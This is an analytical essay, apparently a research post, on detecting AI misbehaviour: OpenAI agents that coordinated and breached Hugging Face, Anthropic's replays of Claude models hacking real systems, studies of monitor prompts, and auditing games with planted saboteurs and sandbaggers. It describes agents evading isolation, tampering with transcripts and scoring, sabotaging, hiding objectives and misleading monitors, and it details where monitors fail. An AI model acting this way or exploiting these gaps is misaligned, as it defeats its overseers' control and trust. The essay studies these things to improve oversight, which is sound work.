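At least two groups had seen the message board before July 5, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response that day did not know about the board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. They therefore treated the third sighting as the first. If they had known, they would have had reason to ask whether agents were using the compromised server to communicate and whether they would start again elsewhere.

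OpenAI is still reviewing how this happened, but its planned changes suggest some of the reasons. It acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. It is now defining which model behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and which teams must join the response. Apparently a person who noticed agents exchanging notes in May had no clear rule for whom to tell. The June case did reach people whose job was to respond, but they decided that the run could continue, and such a decision gives the next team little reason to be suspicious.

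Familiarity with such incidents may have played a part. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee, secondhand, as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Under signal detection theory, if escapes are common, they should be flagged on weaker evidence, but people who see them every week may instead stop counting them as faults. However, one anonymous remark is weak evidence for this.

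The attack became public on July 16, when Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it "earlier this week", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI had rebuilt a server after an intrusion by its own agents only ten days before, but it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. The alert on July 19 didn't lead OpenAI to connect the two events either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's server address and the agents' outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. The attribution, which later prompted Anthropic to search its own records, therefore came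 from matching identifiers during a routine request and didn't require anyone to suspect OpenAI's agents beforehand.

### Hindsight and OpenAI's critics

Anyone who reads this sequence now knows how it ended, which makes the early signs look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. On average, students who had been told that the British won gave that outcome a probability of about 57%, compared with about 34% among those who had not been told the result. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as more likely. The result students were told also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. In a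 second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias largely remained.

The same thing can happen to a reader of incident logs. Once we know about the Hugging Face intrusion, we notice the port sweep and overlook that week's other alerts, whatever they were.

OpenAI writes cautiously that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Others were harsher. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged its monitoring systems inadequate. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes to OpenAI a claim it did not make, although the article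 quotes the original sentence.

Responding earlier would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations in early July, but the intrusion happened in runs that began after the pause. Stopping one run on June 27 would probably not have been enough either. Staff would also have had to conclude that the agents were the problem and change what they allowed the model to do afterwards.

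In June it was hard to foresee that the agents would attack an outside company, and staff can reasonably say that this looks obvious only in hindsight. But OpenAI's own rule was that the agents must be isolated, and both the May team and the June responders saw agents breaking it. They could recognize this without knowing what would happen later. Axios is therefore right that staff failed to act on a warning, at least in June, when they had identified the message board and still let the run continue.

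OpenAI could test the June decision more fairly by removing the dates and names from the June 27 case file, mixing it with files from other alerts that month, and asking responders who don't know the case which runs they would stop. If most of them would not stop the June 27 run, the on-call staff made an ordinary judgment under a bad procedure. OpenAI has not reported doing this, and it might now struggle to find security staff who would not recognize the case.

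### What earlier monitoring would have changed

At the time, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused more on the coding agents its staff used than on research runs. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That is plausible because so many agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts 76 agents that posted on the main July message board within six hours of its first message, about two days before the breach. A monitor that caught only one such transcript in 20 would still have had a 98% chance of flagging at least one of the 76, if its misses were independent. Many agents also wrote openly about the board in their reasoning.

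Replaying stored transcripts can show whether a monitor flags them and how early, provided the monitor sees only what existed at each moment. OpenAI has run this kind of test on another safeguard, a model that reviews risky commands in its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

But replaying a known incident doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for either system, and the rate could well be high for an evaluation that consists of hacking. The monitor may also have been tested on the case that shaped it. For its review of old training records, OpenAI improved its monitor's detection of this type of behavior "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the monitor in OpenAI's claim was improved the same way, its success here is a poor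 guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar fault.

A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the page. The June 27 alert reached staff two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the minimum of one day that OpenAI claims for the new monitor, and they let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore also changed the rule, so that responders should now pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is false. This lowers the criterion for stopping, because staff now need a reason to continue. Whether the new rule would have helped in June depends on what counts as false, since staff knew the alert was accurate but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the run.

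### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on a directed review with seven agreed questions, on topics such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, so it cannot establish why staff let the June run continue.

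The researchers worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the known steps in the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI looked harder and found six, then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The search had missed most of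 the activity, and only a sample drawn independently of it revealed the gap. OpenAI then searched for use of the board itself and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and linked six more to an agent.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They made 12 sweeps through the full set of transcripts, each for a named behavior such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. What they found depended heavily on what they were asked to look for. A first sweep for deception did not pick up that some of the audited agents had tampered with parts of their own transcripts. The researchers discovered the tampering in follow-up work and added a sweep for it. That sweep led them to at least 96 affected transcripts but still missed some known cases. The estimated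 share of agents interested in tampering also depended on the definition used. About 20% of the audited agents showed a clear interest under a narrow definition, compared with around 50% in earlier estimates that were less strict and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

The researchers also tried an open review, in which an AI agent searched all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found conflicts between agents that nobody had asked about.

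Reviewing the AI readers' analysis became the new bottleneck. The analysis ran to well over 1,000 pages, and the researchers had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps. They checked what they could by hand and deferred to the AI readers on much of the rest. One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

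GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too severe because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The researchers noticed no lies in the AI analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. They are less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

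These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The count of messages comes largely from fixed text patterns, so it doesn't depend much on the AI readers' judgment. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks, rests on sweeps by a reader that tended to interpret events as the agents did. A lenient reader would produce the same result even if such attempts were common. OpenAI's own monitors had found no severe deception when its researchers spoke to METR, but that work was unfinished. A sweep by another developer's model, or a test with deliberately planted cases, would be a better check.

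## AI monitors and the context they are given

Researchers can show an AI monitor the same transcript many times and change only the briefing, because the monitor has no memory of earlier readings unless someone puts them in its prompt. A person rereading a transcript already knows what is in it. The monitor's briefing is also in writing, so anyone with access to the prompt can check where it introduces suspicion.

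### The parts of a monitor's prompt

A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model that reviews records by following written instructions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to monitor an agent working in a team chat with another agent. The monitor receives the operator's instructions to the agent, including a rule that protects a certain value, followed by the chat history and questions such as whether the agent has agreed or offered to share the value. It writes out its reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Whoever runs such a monitor picks a threshold, say 7, and the system flags every record whose score reaches it.

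The threshold works like the criterion in signal detection theory, but the wording of the prompt also affects the criterion. Suppose a more alarming prompt adds two points to every score. At a threshold of 7, the monitor would then flag records that used to score 5 or 6. It would still rank the records in the same order, so it would discriminate no better. Raising the threshold to 9 would cancel the change. Anyone who rewords a monitor's prompt therefore needs to remeasure how often it flags ordinary records. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so its criterion depends on the wording alone.

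The most obvious source of suspicion is the fault that the prompt names. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* also uses a second version of the monitor, which forecasts whether the agent will give in. Its prompt differs only in a few passages, which point to signs such as refusals that become weaker, shorter or more conditional. The first version could judge a chat harmless because the agent has not broken the rule yet, while the second could flag the same chat as alarming.

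A prompt can also imply a base rate without stating one. The monitor in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives a score from 0 to 100, which its prompt describes as roughly the probability that an AI assistant has behaved inappropriately. A score of 50 means having no idea, which would be a sensible starting point if half the transcripts were bad. In a company's logs, where perhaps one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a monitor with no evidence either way should give a score close to 0.

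Exemptions make a monitor flag less. The same prompt limits suspicion to cases in which the assistant shares sensitive information externally or misuses it in some other nefarious way, so a monitor that follows it would not flag an assistant that deleted somebody's files. The prompt also includes a reminder that the assistant, although an AI, is qualitatively different from the monitor. This may help prevent the problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

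Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that never receives the monitored model's own account of events. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, the monitor, a classifier, decides whether the agent may take a risky action without asking the user. The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with three slots: what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and it has more than twenty rules for blocking. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

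Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved. It also removes the outputs of the agent's tools, mainly because they may contain hostile instructions. When the company put both back in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

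### Anthropic's replay of three incidents

In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The table gives the share of the model's actions that each monitor would have blocked or flagged.

| Monitor | What it read | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
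| Auto-mode classifier | User messages and actions | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Transcript with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, no rate given |
| Offline monitor | Transcript without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | No flags |

The offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts after the fact. It almost never flagged Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions.

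In a risk update from April 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the monitor, running on Opus 4.6, flagged 1% of the internal traffic it monitored. If the newer version is similar, its 1% flag rate on the break-in was no higher than its rate on ordinary work, so its d′ on this run was about zero. At that rate, Mythos 5's 1,881 actions would have produced about 19 flags. The flags then go through a second filter, which discarded 95% of them in April and would have left about one here.

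Removing the reasoning raised the monitor's hit rate from 1% to 50%, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the version without reasoning. If that rate stayed at 1%, d′ would be 2.33. However, this version may simply flag more transcripts of every kind. A well-behaved model in a hacking exercise also scans networks and steals passwords, and unless somebody runs the monitor on such transcripts, we can't tell how much of the increase in hits is better discrimination.

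In the internal research model's incident, the model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The offline monitor flagged that run, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and put it into words. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the user's messages, the actions and their results, possibly because the harm is hard to recognize from those alone. The model began breaking into neighboring machines around action 772 and recognized a real company at action 1,238. If the flags depended on that recognition, they would have come more than 450 actions into the attack. Opus 4.7's reasoning described its target as real from the start, which may be why the monitor caught about half of its actions.

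A monitor that reads a model's reasoning picks up the model's mistakes about its situation along with its insights. One remedy is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a transcript if either version flags it. This produces more false alarms, at a rate up to the sum of the two versions' rates. Anthropic makes a related point about its own systems when it calls action-level blocking and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary.

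The auto-mode classifier blocked most of what Mythos 5 did, which fits its design, since it never reads the model's arguments. Its 7% block rate on the internal model is harder to explain. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like a regular capture-the-flag exercise, and that the classifier has instructions not to block intended activities in such exercises. This exemption would explain the low rate. But Anthropic mentions no such exemption for the offline monitor, which also missed this run when it couldn't see the model's reasoning. The actions themselves may just have shown few signs of misbehavior. Rerunning the classifier without the exemption, on this transcript and on some well-behaved exercises, would distinguish between the two explanations.

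Denial rates per action can also understate the effect on a whole run. Anthropic says auto mode stops the agent and turns to a human after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If the 7% rate applies to all 1,329 actions in the internal model's run, there would be about 93 denials, well over the limit of 20. Anthropic more cautiously writes that the classifier might not have reliably prevented harm.

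Anthropic also ran the cyber classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 and other models for attacks on the three incidents. The classifiers triggered on every incident within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an offensive security exercise. Even when they scored only the actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them from before the model had reached the internet. They would have stopped the legitimate exercises as well as the incidents, so Anthropic uses neither them nor auto mode in security evaluations. After the incidents, Anthropic built blocking monitors to detect escapes from test environments, and these caught the behavior reliably.

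Anthropic's experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5 is also relevant to how much context a monitor should get. The copies judged single tool outputs to be real far more often than the model had during its run. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because that model spent part of its run working out whether the internet it had reached was real. At the time, it labeled 31% of its evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time labeled 66% as real.

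A monitor that reads a transcript from the beginning reads the same story that misled the model. Showing it one output at a time is a form of blinding, but this also hides any harm that only becomes visible across several steps. The 66% doesn't prove that the copies can tell real systems from simulated ones, because they might call most simulated outputs real too. To check, researchers would also have to show them outputs from a simulated network.

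These results come from three similar incidents, which Anthropic chose because it already knew about them. The actions in each long run also follow from the same few decisions, so a run is closer to one observation than to a thousand. The replays also don't account for how much of the traffic the monitor normally reads. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, the offline monitor reads 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At 0.2%, it would have read about four of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions. A flag rate of 50% would then produce about two flags, and a rate of 1% would almost certainly produce none.

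### The same code under different framings

Controlled tests with both faulty and sound records can show whether a framing changes sensitivity or only the criterion. Code review suits such tests because a function with a known security flaw can be paired with its repaired version. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a known vulnerability and 435 counterparts without it. The neutral prompt asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The other prompts added reassuring or alarming context, or reworded the task, but left the code unchanged.

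The table is based on their results for each model. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher each rate was under the alarming version than under the reassuring one, averaged over the eight models.

| Reassuring version | Alarming version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | +11.4 | +11.4 |
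| A long-time contributor known for efficient code wrote it | A first-time contributor with a record of inefficient code wrote it | +15.2 | +14.1 |
| Recognizing safe code prevents delays | Missing a vulnerability can lead to a breach | +25.2 | +26.1 |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines | +19.6 | +18.3 |
| An earlier analysis marked the code SAFE | An earlier analysis marked it VULNERABLE | +14.6 | +14.0 |
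| The code passed earlier security checks | The code did not pass them | +11.9 | +13.5 |

Hits and false alarms rose by almost the same amount in every row. Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt pair, Shahriar and colleagues found that a one-point difference in the hit rate went with a 0.994-point difference in the false-alarm rate. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved and sensitivity hardly changed.

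The models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code in any context, though. Half of the code was vulnerable, so about half the flags from a reviewer that flagged at random would be correct, and the models' precision stayed close to 0.5 whatever the context. Even a precision of 0.55, at a hit rate of 60%, implies a false-alarm rate of 49% and a d′ of only about 0.3. The experiment therefore shows that an alarming prompt does not give a model an ability it lacks. We can't tell from this data whether suspicion would help or harm a monitor that discriminates well. The researchers also limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted some models' reasoning.

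Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern with six models (*When AI Agrees Too Much*, 2026), most clearly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a firm warning about a particular flaw, Haiku flagged 83% of vulnerable files and 82% of repaired ones. The rates were 9% and 5% after a firm assurance that there was none.

Some of the extra hits were flagged for the wrong reason. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable code samples that GPT-5.2 passed under the neutral prompt but flagged when they were attributed to a security engineer (the opposite of the expected effect). GPT-5.2 identified the actual flaw in two samples, part of it in another two, and the wrong flaw in the other five. In one of those five, a malformed input could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 warned of a pointer problem that did not exist. A study that only counts flags would score all nine as hits. In log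 review, a monitor should therefore have to identify the action it objects to, and whoever measures its hit rate should check whether that action is the faulty one.

The researchers interpret the results as cognitive bias. They argue that if a warning only made the model inspect code more closely, false alarms would not increase, because closer inspection of sound code finds nothing. That rules out better inspection as the explanation, but lowering the criterion is also a rational response to a warning from an earlier analysis, if such analyses are usually right. Hits and false alarms would then rise together, as they did here. Shifting the criterion in response to the statements about delays and breaches can be defended in the same way, since one stresses the harm from a false alarm and the other the harm from a miss, and the best criterion depends on both.

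Two other findings are better evidence of bias. First, reviewers invented flaws, but a reviewer who honestly relied on an earlier verdict would not need to make up a reason. Second, the author's record of writing efficient code, which is weak evidence about security, influenced several of the open models more than the security engineer's credentials did.

The results also fit the prediction that a weak reviewer relies more on prior information than a strong one. Shahriar and colleagues divided the flaws into those a model can recognize from a familiar pattern and those it can find only by following values through the program. The author's identity changed hit rates by about 9 points for the first group and 17 for the second.

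### Earlier verdicts

An earlier verdict can act as an anchor, a first judgment that pulls later ones toward it. Models varied widely around the averages in the table. When an automated analysis had supposedly marked the code as VULNERABLE rather than SAFE, LLaMA 3.3's hit rate was 41 points higher and its false-alarm rate 45 points higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the differences were 28 and 32 points. GPT-5.2 flagged less after the VULNERABLE verdict, with a hit rate 9 points below neutral. Mistral Small 3 was also not swayed by the explicit verdict, but its judgments did shift toward the milder statement that the code had or had not passed its checks. Operators therefore have to test whether a warning makes a given model more suspicious.

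Explicit reassurance changed the hit rate more than a hint did. In five of the six models that generally followed the earlier verdict, replacing "marked SAFE" with "passed the checks" reduced the average effect from about 11 points to 4. The alarming verdict shifted the hit rate by about 8 points in either wording.

In layered review, a flag from an earlier stage justifies more suspicion. But if the second monitor also reads the first one's verdict and reasons, it may repeat them, and the agreement between the two will look like confirmation. Auto mode mostly avoids this problem. Anthropic says the second stage gets the same input as the first, with only the final instruction changed, so it doesn't see the first stage's verdict.

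### Specific and general instructions

The two stages of auto mode also come close to a controlled test of how instructions affect the monitoring of real agent actions. The first stage is told to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer yes or no immediately. Any action it flags then goes to the second stage, which is told to reason carefully. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

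| Setup | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Adding the second stage made the criterion much stricter and, unlike in the code experiments, seems to have improved sensitivity too. The improvement probably comes from the extra reasoning, a form of effort, but the instruction to be cautious changed at the same time. The size of the gain is uncertain because, with only 52 faulty cases, the full system's hit rate could be from about 70% to 90%.

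In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, when a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Naming more dangers in the prompt would not help with such cases. Anthropic tried to fix them by rewording the prompt but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

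How instructions word the task can matter more than how dramatic they are. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, warning the models that a missed vulnerability could cause a breach did not change hit rates relative to the neutral prompt, presumably because the models already assumed this. Telling them that recognizing safe code prevents delays lowered hit rates by 25 points. Asking them to identify violations of security guidelines raised hit rates by 16 points, while asking them to verify that the code followed the guidelines lowered hit rates by 4 points. An operator who wants a neutral reading should therefore avoid wording the task as a compliance check, even though that wording sounds neutral.

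When an AI monitor is told what to look for and the people it is compared with are not, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the briefing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organizers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and auto mode caught 89%. However, auto mode's classifier had a list of dangers to look for, while the testers knew only that they were being evaluated. The result does describe how people approve requests in practice, where Claude Code's users accept 93% of them. The organizers could measure the briefing's effect by giving some testers the classifier's rules.

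A specific briefing can also lead an AI monitoring system to overlook faults the briefing doesn't name. Anthropic's April update describes two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The offline monitor flagged the relevant exchanges, but the second filter, which selects the most worrying cases for human researchers, did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter emphasizes the pathways to the most serious risks. The deletions clearly went against what users wanted, and the company says it would like the system to report such cases.

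For security exercises, Anthropic now recommends telling the monitor which targets the model may attack, what it may do and where the network boundary lies. None of the prompts in the 2026 incidents had stated which systems were in scope. A monitor with a list of permitted targets can check each action against the list instead of having to decide whether the model was right to believe that the internet was a simulation.

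## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Auditing games test investigators who don't know what the fault is, whereas replaying a known incident shows whether a monitor flags a fault that somebody has already found. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to misbehave in some hidden way. A blue team then investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. The organizers know which fault the red team planted, so they can check whether the report is right.

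The blue team does not know what was planted, but its members are about as suspicious as reviewers can be. Unlike reviewers of ordinary logs, they have good reason to spend days on one model and follow up every oddity, because they know that they are in a game and that somebody has probably planted a fault.

### A model that plays to its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) introduced this format with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and stand in for human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the training. The model first read synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring answers with movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training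 taught it to exploit these biases by writing what a reward model would score highly, whether or not the user wanted it. It also learned to hide this, which fitted its objective because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give lower scores to answers that admit to such flaws.

Four teams investigated the model with different degrees of access, and three found the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing a model before and after training, notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

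Asking the model about its goals did not work at all. Having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment was weaker, did work, and about 1.2% of these samples revealed something about the biases. The share was 11.4% when the researchers had the model continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaved strangely. At 1.2%, an investigator needs about 58 samples for an even chance of seeing one revealing answer and about 190 for a 90% chance. Suspicion helps here mainly by making the investigator persist, since someone who is merely curious will stop long before that, but the investigator must also recognize the revealing answer as a clue. Investigators could also recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features a person can interpret.

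Persistence doesn't help if the method cannot expose the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to resist questioning. Both sampling methods then failed almost completely. An AI interrogator also got almost no confessions, even when the researchers had told the interrogator what the model was hiding.

All four teams in the original game investigated a faulty model. Taylor and Bloom, who worked on a later game, point out that it included no sound models for comparison, so a team was not penalized for assuming from the start that its model was faulty. A team is still unlikely to guess the right objective by luck, so the three successes are evidence of skill, but the game did not measure how often auditors would report a fault in a sound model.

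### Three saboteurs among five models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit before a release would notice a model that was trying to sabotage the company. The test included two benign models and three saboteurs, which the researchers trained from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work concerned Anthropic. One of them was asked to fix a crashing program that checked AI outputs for deception, and responded by emptying the program's lists of warning signs. The researchers call the saboteurs overt because they had not trained any of them to evade an audit.

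The audit began with Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the users and computer systems in it to test how the audited model behaves. Another model then scores the transcript. Each run starts from a seed instruction that specifies what to test. Anthropic used about 700 seeds and generated about 2,100 transcripts, apparently for each model, since running every seed once on all five models would already produce 3,500. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

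The researcher classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would achieve this one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that exactly three were saboteurs. The transcripts the researcher found are stronger evidence, since they included clear acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs. In one, a saboteur reasoned in writing about its hidden goal of harming Anthropic.

At ten minutes per transcript, the researcher had time to read only 12 of the roughly 10,500 transcripts in two hours. If ten of a model's 2,100 transcripts were incriminating, a random sample of 12 from that model would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time. The researcher instead read transcripts with high automated scores for concerning or bizarre behavior. The success therefore depended on the coverage of the automated scoring, which let the researcher find and read the right transcripts.

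Suspicion may have helped by giving the researcher a reason to keep opening them. However, no auditor in the game expected five ordinary models, so the effect of suspicion is unknown. The researcher also did not discover during the game that one saboteur, when given only the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems.

The researcher put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at more than 97%, and the chance for each benign model at less than 50%. Those estimates were enough to win the game, but an estimate below 50% does not clear a model. The benign models had given some grounds for concern. In the worst case, one of them, acting as a monitor, filed a clearly false report. The researcher found no further clear examples, and a real audit would have followed up the warning signs. Suspicion in this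 game therefore left some doubt about two sound models, which would have taken extra work to resolve. If the sabotage had been more ambiguous, that doubt could easily have led to a false accusation.

### How evidence gets lost in an average

Without the researcher, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on the most blatant sabotage. Neither the final report nor the average scores identified the other two. Petri had produced evidence of their sabotage, and the summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged it correctly, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

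For example, suppose a judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10, and ten of a saboteur's 2,100 transcripts get a 10 where a benign model's would get a 1. Those ten transcripts add 90 points to the total, which raises the mean by 90/2,100, or about 0.04. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the means of two equally benign models will typically differ by about 0.05 by chance. An auditor comparing averages would therefore miss ten plain cases of sabotage, but an auditor who sorted the transcripts by score would find them at the top of the list.

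The benign models made the averages even less informative. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, often in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated audit would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released model.

A written summary can lose rare evidence in the same way, since anyone condensing 2,100 findings has to leave most of them out, and a summary of typical behavior will leave out the exceptions. Passing the worst cases to the next reader along with the average solves this, but only if single transcripts are incriminating. If a model merely does slightly worse work than it could, every transcript may look like an honest mistake, and the fault may show only in the average. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents investigate this kind of pattern effectively.

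### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute organized with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. A blue team of three or four people tried to find models that were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their real abilities in a test. The red team submitted two sandbaggers and three sound models, and gave two of the sound models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

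In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every other model.

| Model | What it really was | Credence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
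|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It accused all three sound models and named Cedar, a faulty one, as the only model fit for release. With training access, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 correct answers expected from coin tosses.

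Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its credences to improve its chances of winning. Under the rules, a true belief of 70% was useless for any model, so the team had to round it up to 90% or down to 50%. In phase two, it put both Oak and Maple at 49%, just under the threshold. The direction of the team's errors is more informative than their size, and in phase one the errors leaned heavily towards guilt.

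Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original model as a trusted reference but assumed that Yew was more capable, so it found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. This behavior was ordinary, and Taylor and colleagues attribute the error to the team's priors.

Baobab scored 49.9% on a difficult science test, well above the reference model's 30%. An AI agent that compared transcripts for the team suggested that a score so close to 50% might have been chosen to look neither too weak nor too strong. By that reasoning, any score would look suspicious. The agent also cited nonsensical arithmetic and gibberish in Baobab's answers, which is better evidence of something wrong, though not of sandbagging.

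The team based most of its phase-one verdicts on how models responded to different prompts. It expected a sandbagger to improve much more than a sound model when the prompt changed, so it tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses. But many of the prompts helped sound models as much or more. Part of this may have been luck. If a model gets half the questions right and is tested with 16 equally useless prompts on 100 questions each, its best score will on average be about nine percentage points above its true accuracy. The team's one correct accusation, against Oak, rested on an improvement of eight points. Each additional prompt gives a suspicious investigator another chance to see a large improvement by luck, so the improvement required for an accusation should rise with the number of prompts tried.

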